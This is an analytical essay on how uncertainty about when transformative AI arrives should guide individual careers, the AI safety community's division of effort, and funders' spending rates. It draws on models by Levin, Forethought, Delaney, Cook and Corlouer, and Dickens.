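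Even someone who knew exactly what would have happened might not be able to divide importance into shares. Suppose a catastrophe is avoided only if a government passes a safety law in 2028 and then enforces it in 2034. Failure in either year would cause the catastrophe, so each decision, considered alone, seems to deserve all the importance, but Levin's method requires the shares to add up to 100%. Giving each year half is a reasonable convention, but others are possible, and a person choosing between working in 2028 and working in 2034 will get different advice depending on the convention. The early decision may also shape the later one. If the 2028 law determines who will run the enforcement agency, the people who drafted it have some of the influence over the 2034 decision.

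In Levin's defence, people who use a simpler method make the same kind of assumptions without writing them down. Treating the median arrival date as a deadline means assuming that no later decision matters and that every earlier year offers equal leverage. Nobody can check those assumptions either, and the first is almost certainly wrong. One reader of the Multiplier post, a recent graduate who already had a master's, said the specific numbers were very clarifying. They do make it easy to see what the conclusion depends on, provided the reader changes a few of them and doesn't stop at the comparison of 61 with 87.

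### How soon a junior employee can matter

Levin assumes that a person's work affects decisions in the same period they do it. That is generous for the first two years of an entry-level job, because new employees need time to learn the work and earn their colleagues' trust, and a good policy idea can take years to reach anyone with the power to adopt it.

Suppose the person's work takes two years to affect a decision. Even if they start work in January 2027, they influence nothing before 2029, so they miss the 15 points for the earlier period whether or not they take the degree, and the weight of 3 has no effect. If we count decisions up to the end of 2036 and spread importance evenly within each period, going straight to work scores 45 and the degree scores 45.5. With a one-year delay, going straight to work is still clearly better, scoring about 68 to the degree's 54 (before rescaling,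 and with all 15 points in 2027 and 2028).

The case for hurrying is strong for someone who could join a congressional office that is already drafting an AI bill, and much weaker for someone who would spend two years as a research assistant. Before accepting a particular job, a person can also find out how long the delay would be.

The degree is a form of career capital, meaning skills, credentials and contacts that are useful later. Delaney's *What timelines to act on* lists building career capital among the things best suited to medium and long timelines. The person could also delay the degree, working in 2027 and 2028 and studying in 2029 and 2030. With Levin's weights and an even spread within each period, this scores 90.5 points before rescaling, against 90 for never taking the degree and 63 for taking it now. With equal leverage, it scores 60.5, against 60 for never and 63 for now.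 Working first is the best option in the first case and within about 4% of the best in the second, and it lets the person see two more years of AI progress before committing. The main drawback is that people who put off a degree may never take it, as Levin's leave of absence suggests.

None of these calculations accounts for whether the person would be good at the job. On the EA Forum, where he posts as tlevin, Levin has written that the most helpful parts of career conversations often come from asking about someone's strengths and weaknesses and which kinds of work they have enjoyed. In a couple of cases, the conversation had made little progress for more than twenty minutes before anyone asked, and asking immediately led to more progress than the rest of the call. Under his leverage weights, the degree has to double a person's yearly impact to be worth taking now. No degree will do that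 for most people, but one might for someone who would be miserable in a junior government job and excellent at work that requires a master's.

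## A community's choice: which arrival dates to prepare for

As a group, the people who work on AI risk can prepare for early and late arrival at once, while one person deciding whether to take a degree can do only one thing in 2027. The group has to choose how to divide its effort between early and late arrival. Kokotajlo raised this choice in a 2020 question to LessWrong readers. His timelines had been shortening, and he and many of his colleagues were rethinking their priorities. He suspected there were general reasons to favour plans for short or long timelines, apart from how likely each was, but he was very unsure which reasons mattered most.

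In 2026, Delaney listed such reasons on both sides and leaned slightly towards preparing for earlier dates. Delaney also noted that people had given far more attention to how likely different timelines were than to how much they could achieve in each.

### Reasons to prepare for early arrival

Greenblatt argued for preparing for early dates in a comment on Ord's essay. He agreed with Ord that forecasts should be broad, but thought most people, or at least most skilled labour, should still focus on short timelines. Two of his reasons, neglect and predictability, are the ones behind Levin's leverage weights. He also thought that early arrival is more dangerous, and that people plan better for something close at hand.

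Neglect is the most familiar of these reasons. If AI systems can do all of AI research by the end of 2027, most of the people who will work on the danger before then are already working on it, and each makes up a large part of the effort. By 2035 governments and companies will probably have put in far more effort. But neglect may not fall steadily. Somebody answering Kokotajlo's question pointed out that very long timelines probably include an AI winter, a slump in which people may stop working on AI safety and come to regard it as discredited. A small group preparing for 2045 could then again be almost the only people working on the problem.

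Predictability is a more consistent reason to prepare for early dates. A person preparing for 2028 has a good idea which companies will matter and how their systems will work. By contrast, Delaney writes, it is hard to say what anyone should do now about AI that arrives after a deep AI winter and doesn't use language models at all. Nobody had built a large language model nine years before Ord wrote, and he accepts that the world will look very different by the time AI arrives late, though he wants more work on that case.

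Delaney's remaining practical reason is that people who prepare for early arrival can make new plans if it doesn't happen, whereas people who prepared for late arrival can't get the lost years back. Greenblatt adds that work aimed at short timelines tends to stay useful on long ones, and that the reverse is less often true. Forethought partly agrees, since work aimed at short timelines builds a research community that can turn to other problems later.

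Greenblatt also said that this work generally does little harm if timelines turn out to be long. One reader doubted this, because AI companies use the same reasoning to justify building the most powerful systems themselves. They argue that if the technology is coming soon anyway, careful people should lead its development. Ord worries instead that if years pass and nothing dramatic happens, politicians may stop listening to the people who warned them. A group that had lost its credibility would benefit much less from the option to switch.

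### Reasons to prepare for late arrival

A field that has longer to grow can do more. The effective altruism community supplies much of the money and many of the people for AI safety, and Forethought estimates that it has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, a field would be two to six times as large after eight years.

Growth can also reverse. According to the newsletter version of Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, the money donors had committed to the community rose from $10 billion in 2015 to $46 billion in 2021. But $16.5 billion of the later figure came from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022.

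The field's future growth and its neglect today are largely the same fact, and people can easily count it as a reason to prepare for late arrival and again as a reason to prepare for early arrival. A field six times as large will reduce the risk more in total, but each member will make a smaller difference. Growth is therefore a reason to prepare for late arrival now only if today's work causes some of that growth, for instance by training people who go on to train others.

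Some work can't be hurried. Delaney gives the examples of movement building and certain international agreements, in which each step has to wait for the one before. Forethought adds outreach to school pupils, support for candidates in state elections who may later reach national office, and building up AI safety research in China. Ord recalls that when he met Allan Dafoe, a founder of the field of AI governance, about ten years before writing his essay, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by the term. Hundreds of people now work in the field. Anyone who wants an equivalent field to exist in 2036 probably has to start it now, and can't rely on switching to that work later.

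Careers also take time to develop. Many people in AI safety are young and will have much more influence in ten years. Delaney adds that anyone who thinks the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to regulate AI should expect a better chance of success if AI arrives after the administration leaves office.

Slow projects are still risky. Ord's rough guess is that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it would remain their best option about half the time once they allowed for AI timelines. If planners have been ruling such projects out, that share would be surprisingly high.

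### Whether danger increases leverage

Greenblatt thinks that people can usually achieve more in riskier worlds, and says this view depends on how large he thinks the risk is. As Delaney's list shows, someone who thinks a catastrophe fairly unlikely should expect most of the danger to come from unusually early arrival, which is a reason to prepare for early dates. But someone who thinks a catastrophe almost certain has reason to prepare for late dates, because they may expect humanity to survive only if AI arrives late.

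A simple model makes both arguments more exact. Suppose the chance of success rises along an S-shaped (logistic) curve as people put in more effort. A little more effort then raises the chance in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of success without it. The effect is greatest when *p* is 50% and small when success or failure is already close to certain.

An optimist might give humanity a 60% chance if AI arrives early and 90% if it arrives late. Multiplying each chance of success by the chance of failure gives 0.24 and 0.09, so the same effort achieves 2.7 times as much on early arrival. A pessimist might put the chances at 2% and 20%, which gives about 0.02 and 0.16, so the same effort achieves eight times as much on late arrival. The two could therefore agree on when AI is likely to arrive and still be right, given their own estimates of humanity's chances, to prepare for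 different dates.

Delaney suggests that, for an optimist, half of all the danger might come from the earliest fifth of the distribution of arrival dates. But this doesn't show that anyone can reduce that danger. If AI arrives too early for new work to take effect, the danger may be at its greatest and leverage close to zero.

### How much a future without takeover is worth

Preventing an AI takeover achieves more if the future that follows is a good one. Mia Taylor and the philosopher William MacAskill built a model around this point in the research note Forethought published in January 2026, which distinguishes two ways to improve the long-run future. Reducing the risk of takeover is worth the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of a future without takeover. Improving that future is worth the size of the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding takeover.

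The newsletter version gives the formula, for any one arrival date:

Gain = (*P*ₓ − *P*ᵦ)*K*ᵦ + *P*ₓ(*K*ₓ − *K*ᵦ)

*P* is the chance of avoiding takeover, and *K* is the value of the future if people avoid it, on a scale from 0 (as bad as takeover) to 1 (the best achievable future). The subscript *b* marks the values without the extra work, and *x* marks the values with it. Suppose a project raises *P* from 0.70 to 0.72 and *K* from 0.20 to 0.21. The rise in *P* adds 0.02 × 0.20, or 0.004, and the rise in *K* adds 0.72 × 0.01, or 0.0072. The rise in *K* is smaller but adds more value, because most futures without takeover still fall far short of the best.

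Taylor and MacAskill estimated *K* for three dates at which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. They assumed that nearly all the value lies in futures close to the best possible, and that reaching one requires several things to go right. Each percentage below assumes that everything in the rows above it has gone well.

| | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
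|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| They reflect well and can bargain with others | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Value of the future, as published | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
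| Value from multiplying the rows | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

Extreme concentration of power means that fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources. Taylor's reasoning about this row shows how 2035 comes out best. If AI research is fully automated in 2027, Taylor gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over every rival, and a 22% risk of a coup if it does. China has only a 10% chance of gaining the advantage, but a roughly 50% risk of extreme concentration if it does. The total risk of extreme concentration is about 24%. If automation comes in 2035, the world has had longer to prepare and the risk of a coup after an American win falls to 10%, but China's chance of winning rises to 30%, so the total falls only to about 20%. For 2045, China's chance is 50%, and the total risk is higher than for 2027.

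A lot therefore depends on China catching up. Forethought thinks it could because China may learn to make advanced chips itself, and because a later surge in AI may depend more on industrial production, where China is strong. If China's chance stayed at 10% and the United States gained the difference, Taylor's first row would rise to about 87% for 2035. Even with the other rows unchanged, the future would be worth over 40% more if AI arrived in 2035 than if it arrived in 2027.

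### The 29% to 54% threshold

These values give a rule for choosing between dates. Cutting takeover risk by *r* points gains *r* × *K*, so work on 2027 is better than work on 2035 if the ratio of *r* in 2027 to *r* in 2035 is greater than the ratio of *K* in 2035 to *K* in 2027. The second ratio is 0.27/0.21, or 1.29, on Taylor's figures and 0.068/0.044, or 1.54, on MacAskill's. Work on 2027 is therefore better only if it cuts risk by at least 29% more than work on 2035 would, on Taylor's figures, or 54% more, on MacAskill's. MacAskill's values of *K* for these two dates are only about a fifth to a quarter of Taylor's, but the choice depends only on the ratios.

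The published figure of 0.14 for Taylor's 2045 case looks like an arithmetic slip, since the four rows multiply to 0.157. Correcting it reduces the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 93% to about 75%. The order of the three dates and the comparison between 2027 and 2035 don't change.

A bigger weakness is that most of 2035's advantage over 2027 comes from the bottom two rows, which cover whether people have good values and reflect well on them. Without those rows, 2035 would be worth only 4% more than 2027 by Taylor's estimates and 6% more by MacAskill's. Taylor calls the estimates in both rows "illegible guesses", and MacAskill was particularly unconfident about the last row.

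Both admit that the result is fragile. They first expected later dates to be better, because early arrival seemed so chaotic, and had not fully appreciated how much China's growing influence would count against late arrival. They say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked 2027 first. They put more trust in the general point that people should consider how good the future will be as well as how much risk they can remove, which seems right. Their numbers are mainly useful for showing that a plausible difference in the value of the future is around a third or a half, rather than a factor of ten.

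The threshold also assumes that the two dates are equally likely. Forethought deliberately left probabilities out, but anyone using the result has to account for them. Someone who thinks AI is twice as likely to arrive in 2027 as in 2035 should prefer to prepare for 2027 even if they can cut the risk from a 2027 arrival by only 65% to 77% as much as the risk from a 2035 arrival. Someone who thinks 2027 is half as likely should prefer it only if they can cut the risk by 2.6 to 3.1 times as much.

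Estimates of the chance of very early arrival have changed by more than that during 2026. Redwood Research's spring update nearly doubled one such estimate, and the November revision by Lifland and colleagues was even larger. Mowshowitz reported that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. When a community is choosing which dates to prepare for, a doubling in the relative likelihood of one date matters more than everything in Taylor and MacAskill's table.

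### Who should prepare for which date

Forethought gives different advice to different people. It says that researchers and policy specialists who already know the field and can start at once should probably prepare for the earlier dates. It finds it plausible that they can meet the threshold, but doesn't calculate whether they do.

Its own growth figures allow a rough check. If each doubling of the field removes the same amount of risk, one more person's contribution is inversely proportional to the field's size. If the field grows by 10% a year, someone whose own abilities and influence stay the same achieves 2.1 times as much in 2027 as in 2035, well above the threshold of 1.54. But at that rate, a person should prefer 2035 if their own influence grows by more than about 4% to 7% a year. If the field grows by 25% a year, the figure is 18% to 21%. Many people early in their careers can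 expect their influence to grow faster than the lower figure, and a few can expect to exceed the higher one. This supports Delaney's advice that staff at leading AI companies focus on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones.

The date of the advice matters too. Forethought thinks that work against takeover has the most leverage if AI arrives in two to ten years. When the note came out, the end of 2027 was almost two years away, but in December 2026 it is about one. A year is enough time for an AI company to change how it monitors its own systems, but someone who has yet to learn the subject will struggle to contribute anything in that time. News made early arrival look more likely just as the opportunities to prepare for it were running out, so there was more reason to prepare but less that people could still do.

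Forethought advises funders to prepare for AI arriving closer to 2035. If it arrives in 2027, skilled people will be scarcer than money, because new organisations can't hire and train staff fast enough to use tens of billions of dollars well. A later and slower takeoff might include a long period in which funders can pay for AI systems to do safety research while people still control them. Once a system can do a job, a funder can run as many copies as the budget allows without recruiting anyone. That makes money more useful on longer timelines, if the copies are safe and affordable.

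People trying to improve the future after AI arrives, for example by preventing coups or helping society reason better, should tentatively prepare for it to arrive around 2045. Their work only matters if humanity avoids AI takeover, and Forethought expects the chance of avoiding it to be higher the later AI arrives. Forethought gives no figures, but if the chance were 60% for arrival in 2027 and 80% for 2045, the same improvement would be worth a third more in expectation in the 2045 case.

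But people may be less able to improve outcomes by then. The AI safety community has close ties to today's leading companies, and would lose much of its influence if a government ran the leading project or if China took the lead. Given the probabilities above, the advice would reverse if the improvement people could make fell by more than a quarter. Forethought also sees reasons to expect larger improvements later, since researchers have analysed some of the main threats in depth for only a few years, and it doesn't know which effect is stronger.

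Greenblatt finds this the most appealing argument against his position. He doesn't currently accept that a large share of work should go to improving the future, or that such work has more leverage if timelines are long, but he is very uncertain about both. His disagreement with Taylor and MacAskill is partly about which problem to work on, so knowing the arrival date wouldn't resolve it.

### Planning for the 30th percentile

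Delaney thinks the reasons for focusing on shorter timelines are a bit stronger, and suggests people should perhaps focus on the 30th percentile of their forecast. This is the date by which they think there is a 30% chance AI will have arrived, so it is earlier than the median.

The date the rule gives varies by years depending on the forecast. Redwood Research's April estimate puts the 30th percentile for full automation of AI research around the start of 2029. Lifland and colleagues' equivalent date for a Superhuman AI Researcher is now some time in 2027. Ord's broader forecast for transformative AI suggests a 30th percentile in the early 2030s. A student following the rule could reasonably start a doctorate if they used Ord's forecast, but not if they used either of the others.

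An early percentile has the advantage of moving less when forecasters disagree about the distant future. If the 30th percentile falls before 2040, it stays the same when a forecaster moves all the probability after 2040 to after 2060. For the same reason, the rule doesn't account for how much useful work could be done for worlds where AI arrives later.

Delaney admits that the rule is very simplistic, and that in theory people should weigh their impact across all timelines. It works best as a tie-breaker for someone who must pick one date and has no special reason to prefer another. If a whole community followed it, nobody would prepare for AI arriving in 2045. By Taylor and MacAskill's reasoning, that would neglect the scenarios where work on improving the future may do the most good.

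### Five hundred workers and two dates

A toy case from 2023 seems to show that a community should put nearly everything into the earlier date first. Suppose only 500 people will ever work on AI safety, and AI will arrive in either 2033 or 2043, with equal probability. A planner in 2023 wants to give each possibility the same total effort. If AI doesn't arrive in 2033, all 500 people will spend the next ten years preparing for 2043, which is 5,000 person-years. To give 2033 as much, the planner has to assign all 500 people to it for the whole first decade. Splitting them evenly in 2023 would give 2,500 person-years to the earlier date and 7,500 to the later one.

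The arithmetic is correct, and it explains why splitting people evenly between the dates today wouldn't split the total effort evenly. The result depends on the dates, though. If the later date were 2038, there would be 7,500 person-years in total, and each date would get 3,750. The planner would then assign 375 people to 2033 and have the other 125 start preparing for 2038 immediately.

It also depends on the probabilities, up to a point. Suppose the planner divides total effort among the dates in proportion to their probabilities. If 2033 has a 25% chance, it should get 2,500 of the 10,000 person-years, so 250 of the 500 workers should start on it. At 40%, 400 should. At 50% or more, all 500 should, so raising the forecast from 60% to 80% would not change the plan. Better forecasts could therefore help a community a lot while it thinks early arrival is fairly unlikely, but very little once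 it thinks early arrival is more likely than not.

The most questionable assumption is that a year of work for 2043 achieves the same amount whenever someone does it. A person who founds a research field in 2025 may achieve far more by 2043 than a person who founds it in 2035. Suppose each early year achieves as much as two later ones, and that each doubling of effort on either date does the same amount of good. If the dates are equally likely, the planner should now assign 375 people to 2033 and 125 to 2043. The earlier date then gets 3,750 person-years and the later one gets the equivalent of 7,500. Moving one more worker between the dates for a year would change both totals by the same proportion, so the planner can't gain by it. The planner should no longer aim for equal total effort, because early work on the later date achieves more than later work does.

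A community therefore has a strong reason to put early arrival first when the work it postpones can wait, but only a weak one when the benefits of that work compound. Forethought makes the same distinction when it warns that not all long-timelines work can be postponed without loss. A community could act on this by having most of its researchers study current systems while a minority recruits students or builds ties with researchers in China.

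In practice, no community starts with 500 unassigned workers, so an extra person should go wherever present effort falls furthest short. But nobody has counted how much effort goes to each date. Ord suspects, but isn't sure, that people in the field are betting on early arrival rather than just hedging against it. One reader objected that much of the research on problems other than alignment assumes long timelines without asking who would solve those problems if AI came soon. Both could be right if alignment researchers mostly prepare for early dates and the other researchers for late ones. Delaney suggests analysing where the effort goes, which would be much easier than forecasting AI and might change more people's plans.

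The toy case also leaves out money. A funder can invest money and spend it when the arrival date is clearer, whereas the 500 workers can't save their 2025 hours for 2040.

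## A funder's choice: how fast to spend

A funder who saves money until the forecast is clearer loses the work that money could have paid for in the meantime. Until 2022, most of the formal advice was to wait. Economists had modelled "patient philanthropists", who give nearly as much weight to the distant future as to the present, and found that they should invest now and spend more later. Estimates of the best spending rate for the effective altruism community were just over 1% of its capital a year.

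In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) added AI timelines to the calculation. They concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital for AI risk each year, and in some cases 35%. They estimated that actual spending was at most 3%.

### Money, preparedness and success

The model has one funder who controls all the community's money for reducing AI risk. Each year the funder spends some on research and some on influence, and invests the rest. Research covers whatever would help make AGI safe if the community had full control of it, such as technical knowledge and skilled researchers. Influence is how much control the community actually has, whether through laws or through personal contacts at AI companies.

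Research and influence together make up preparedness. The chance that AGI goes well rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, which is steepest in the middle. The funder chooses the spending plan that maximises

*U* = ∫ *p*(*t*) · *Q*(*t*) · e^(−δ*t*) d*t*

where *t* is the time from now and *p*(*t*) is the funder's AI timeline, the probability density of AGI arriving at time *t*. *Q*(*t*) is the chance of success if it arrives then, and δ is a discount rate of 2% a year, mainly for the risk that some other catastrophe makes the work useless first. So the funder takes each possible arrival date, multiplies its probability by the chance of success on that date, applies the discount and adds up the results. Cook and Corlouer call the total utility.

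The S-curve is

*Q*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*l*(*S*(*t*) − *S*₀)))

*S*(*t*) is preparedness, *S*₀ is the level of preparedness that gives a 50% chance of success, and *l* sets how steep the curve is. (The formula in the paper's technical description lacks the "1/", but a simplified version elsewhere in the appendix has it.) Preparedness combines the stock of research, *R*, with the stock of influence, *I*:

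*S* = (γ*R*^ρ + (1 − γ)*I*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here γ is the weight on research, and ρ determines how well research can make up for a lack of influence, or the reverse.

Spending adds to the stocks of research and influence, with steeply diminishing returns. Cook, who supplied the estimates, assumed that the research gained in a year rises with research spending to the power 0.3. Spending ten times as much in a year therefore buys only about twice the research. Ignoring interest, $1 billion spread evenly over ten years buys about five times as much research as $1 billion spent in one. The exponent for influence is lower, at 0.2, and half of any influence fades within about three years. The price of influence also rises as others compete for it, eventually to 50 times its 2015 level. But unspent money grows by 20% a year at first and by 8.5% later.

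### What the model recommends

The table shows the average share of capital to spend each year from 2022 to 2030. The figures in brackets show the improvement in utility over spending a steady 4% a year, half on research and half on influence.

| Difficulty of success | Median AGI date 2030 | Median AGI date 2040 | Median AGI date 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (+38%) | 18% (+18%) | 15% (+12%) |
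| Medium | 30% (+39%) | 12% (+15%) | 10% (+12%) |
| Hard | 35% (+12%) | 6–8% (+6%) | 5–9% (+2%) |

The ranges in the bottom row are there because Cook and Corlouer give slightly different figures in different places.

If AGI is coming soon, a funder who thinks success is hard should spend faster to reach the steep part of the S-curve. If AGI is further off, the same funder should save more and reach the steep part later with more money. Occasionally, the model favors saving even for a funder who expects AGI soon, in case it comes late, because nothing the funder could afford would help much if it came early. This result requires a low discount rate, among other conditions, and Cook and Corlouer don't recommend this strategy in most cases.

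In all nine cases, the recommended spending rate is higher than the 3% that funders were spending, so a funder in 2022 could have been badly wrong about AI timelines and still have known to spend faster.

The size of the increase is much less certain. The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook says he spent at least five minutes on each, "sometimes no more". In a later addition, he replaced most of the single estimates with ranges and looked for spending rates that did well across those ranges. The best constant rate was 4% to 6% a year, and the best two-stage plan was about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. He used few samples, but a funder who is unsure of the inputs has more reason to follow these rates than any single cell in the table.

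### A warning shortly before AGI

Cook and Corlouer also consider what happens if funders get a reliable warning that AGI is close and can spend some of their savings at the last minute. Utility is 36% higher than with no warning if they can spend 10% of their money over six months, and 56% higher if they can spend 20% over a year. An increase of 36% would turn a 30% chance of success into about 41%, which is as much as most funders could gain by choosing a better spending plan.

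But these are the least reliable figures in the paper. Phil Trammell, whose work on patient philanthropy Cook and Corlouer cite, noticed that the value of spending after the warning, compared with spending before it, seems to depend on the units in which the model counts money. This happens because the two kinds of spending have different exponents, 0.3 for ordinary research and 0.05 for last-minute research. Counting in dollars instead of millions of dollars multiplies the output of ordinary spending by 63 and that of last-minute spending by 2, so the change of units alone makes last-minute spending look about thirty times less useful relative to ordinary spending.

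The nine cases in the table assume no last-minute spending, so this error doesn't affect them. The later runs with ranges use the same exponent before and after the warning, so they should avoid the error too. But Trammell found other problems and thought they made the paper's numerical conclusions unreliable.

Trammell also had a more basic reservation, which was that the approach is largely right only for someone who can allocate the entire AI safety budget. A funder with part of the budget has to consider what other funders will do and how they will respond, which makes the problem a game and much harder to solve. His own simple model of such a game led him to different conclusions. This issue matters a good deal more now than it did in 2022, when a couple of donors supplied most of the money.

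### What a better forecast is worth to a funder

In December 2022 Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, used the model to put a value on the forecast itself. He took two timelines, a short one with a median of 2027 and the Metaculus forecast of the time, with a median of 2039. A funder who gives each of them some credence has a best spending plan. If the credences change, so does the plan, and the benefit of having changed it is

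Gain = *U*(new plan) / *U*(old plan) − 1

with both utilities worked out according to the new beliefs.

The gains are substantial for a complete change of mind. In Cook's examples, they are 20% and 35% for the two directions in the model of money, and 18% and 45% in a second model, in which a community decides when to use up its stock of skills, people and trust. But there is little or no gain if the credences move by less than 10 percentage points.

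A ten-point change in a funder's credence in the short timeline could easily move their median date by two years. In Cook's figures, raising that credence from zero to 25% moves the median from 2039 to 2033. The funder could ignore a two-year shift, even though forecasters would report it as news.

A simpler example, which isn't Cook's, shows why. Suppose AGI will arrive at the end of either period one or period two. Money saved in the first period doubles by the second, each period's research is proportional to that period's spending to the power 0.3, and the funder wants as much research as possible before AGI arrives. If the two dates are equally likely, the best plan is to spend 67% of the money in the first period. If the early date becomes 60% likely, the best share rises to 73%. But a funder who still spends 67% loses only about 0.2% of the expected research, because plans close to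 the best one do nearly as well.

### Which mistake costs more

Cook gives two answers about which mistake about timelines is worse, and they can't both be true in general. In his summary, moving from near certainty in the medium timeline to the short one is worth 40%, and moving the other way is worth 20%, so being wrongly sure that there is plenty of time is the worse mistake. In his analysis of the results, the gains are greater for people who are very confident in short timelines, and greatest if they are mistaken and success is hard.

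The two-period example supports the analysis, but only weakly. A funder who is certain of the late date spends 43% of the money in the first period, and if AGI comes early, spending everything would have produced 29% more research. A funder who is certain of the early date spends everything in the first period, and if AGI comes late, a better plan would have produced 82% more. But a funder who is only 95% sure of the early date holds back just under 2% of the money, which reduces the 82% to 33%. The equivalent figure for a funder who is 95% sure of the late date is 28%. The small reserve helps so much because, with an exponent of 0.3, the first few dollars spent in any period are by far the most productive. It would help less if returns diminished more gently.

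Cook concludes that work on timelines has the greatest potential gains for people already highly convinced of short ones. That is true of those who turn out to be wrong. But someone who is 95% sure expects a forecast to confirm their view, so they have less reason to pay for one than a funder who is unsure. In the two-period example, a perfect forecast is worth only 2.7% in expectation to the funder who is 95% sure. It is worth 6% to one who thinks the dates equally likely, because it raises the expected research from 1.33 to 1.41 times what spending everything at once would produce.

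In 2022, a perfect forecast of AI timelines might not have changed a funder's next decision. Cook points out that the community was spending far less than it should have under even the medium timeline, so it had reason to spend more whichever timeline was right.

### A model in which money keeps its value

Michael Dickens reached much lower spending rates in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* His funder also controls all the money, and decides once a decade how much of it to spend on safety research. Humanity survives if total spending reaches an unknown threshold before AGI arrives. If the median date for AGI is around 2050, spending peaks at 3% a year. If the median is only ten years away, spending is 5% for the first decade. If it is a century away, the funder spends nothing for fifty years and then about 1% a year.

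In both models, shorter timelines mean faster spending. They differ on what unspent money is worth after AGI. Cook and Corlouer give it no value, while in Dickens's model a surviving funder can spend it on other good things, and its value rises with the logarithm of the amount. In an earlier draft, Dickens left this value out, and the optimal spending rate was a much larger share each decade, sometimes everything at once. He thought the omission made the question trivial, because a donor who can buy only one thing will obviously buy a lot of it.

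This assumption matters more than the date. Bringing AGI forward from 2050 to about ten years away raises Dickens's spending rate from 3% to 5%. For a similar median date, Cook and Corlouer recommend 25% to 35%. A funder choosing between the two models would learn more by working out what money will be good for after AGI than by better estimating when AGI will come. Dickens himself thought it more likely than not that the community was spending too slowly.

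Both models represent the range of possible AGI dates with a log-normal curve, which starts at zero and gives little weight to the next few years. *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* compares this with a Pareto curve, and finds that a funder using the Pareto curve would give more at first and then cut back quickly. Two funders with the same median date could therefore reasonably spend at different speeds. The essay also recommends redoing the calculation before each donation, if only because the fact that AGI hasn't arrived yet is evidence about when it will.

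### What has changed since 2022

Cook and Corlouer published their model on 24 October 2022. They estimated the community's wealth at $32.3 billion, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX collapsed the next month. They based their assumed growth of 20% a year on the increase from $10 billion in 2015. Without Bankman-Fried's money, growth over the same period would have been about 7% a year.

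With half the starting money, utility in the model falls from 0.317 to 0.219, a loss of 31%. For a funder with a 2040 median, that is a larger loss than from any of the timing mistakes in the table. Slower growth and a smaller budget also lower the recommended spending rate, although Cook and Corlouer found that even with lower growth it stayed above the rate at which the community was spending.

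The timelines have moved in the opposite direction. The Metaculus median for AGI was 2040 when they wrote, and by July 2026 it was November 2030. In their most urgent case, AGI was about eight years away. A funder who accepts the current Metaculus forecast has about half that time. Lifland and colleagues' forecasts are earlier still.

Cook and Corlouer assumed that progress in AI doesn't affect safety research. They knew this was false but expected it to make little difference. Of their assumptions, this one has held up worst. If AI can soon do safety research, a dollar spent in 2029 may buy something quite different from a dollar spent today, and this is now the main point in dispute among funders.

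### From $168 million to $1 billion

By 2022, Levin's employer Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, had given $243.5 million over seven years to reduce risks from AI, by Cook and Corlouer's count. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Its annual total for technical AI safety, security and building up the field was $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and should exceed $1 billion in 2026. These three totals cover the same areas, so relabelling doesn't explain the sixfold rise.

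Whether that is fast enough under the 2022 model depends on the total money available. $1 billion a year is 25% of the $4 billion that Cook and Corlouer assumed for AI safety, but only 5% of $20 billion.

Emily Oehlsen, Coefficient Giving's president, gives two main reasons for spending faster. The first is that transformative AI may arrive within a few years. Oehlsen's own timelines have shortened because of rapid progress, coding agents, AI companies' revenue and daily use of AI. The second is that a lot of new philanthropic money may be coming. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so money they receive today is worth more than money they receive in two years, and a larger field could put the new money to better use.

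Only the first reason depends on when AI arrives. Oehlsen also thinks most of the work would be worth doing on long timelines, and says staff time is the main limit on doing more. Coefficient Giving has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs one active approval besides the investigator's. Twelve days after first talking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million to help him set up an institute. If a forecaster showed that AGI was fifteen years away, the organisation would probably slow down somewhat, but it would still want to approve grants faster and hire more people to make them.

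This growth is relevant to one reader's old objection to Cook and Corlouer. The reader suspected that funders were already paying for everything worth funding, and that spending much more would make the community look wasteful. Coefficient Giving now reports more good opportunities than people to work on them. But it is judging its own grants, and nobody can yet say whether the $160 million it gave Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, will achieve as much per dollar as the small grants of 2022 did.

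Coefficient Giving also funds forecasting, and renewed its support for Epoch AI with $68 million over three years, or about $23 million a year. Set against $1 billion a year, that pays for itself if it makes the other grants a little over 2% more effective. Judging by the two-period example, better timing alone might achieve that, but only with forecasts far more accurate than any so far. Epoch AI also studies AI's abilities and economic effects, which could help a funder decide what to support as well as when.

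Some large funders have been much slower to spend. The OpenAI Foundation, which has over $100 billion in assets, planned to spend less than 1% of that in 2026. *AI 161 Part 2* criticised this because OpenAI itself aims to automate AI research in 2028, and because most of the planned spending was for causes that have little to do with the resulting danger.

### Giving before other donors arrive

The expected wave of money comes largely from people who own shares in AI companies. Kaufman (2025), in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, applies this to a single donor. Suppose others will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and the donor has $200,000. Keeping half of it until next year would add 1% to the charity's budget then, while giving that half now would add 9% to this year's. This is the simplest form of Trammell's point about other funders. Applying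 it requires forecasting when Anthropic's staff will be able to sell their shares and whether they will give the money away, but not when AGI will arrive.

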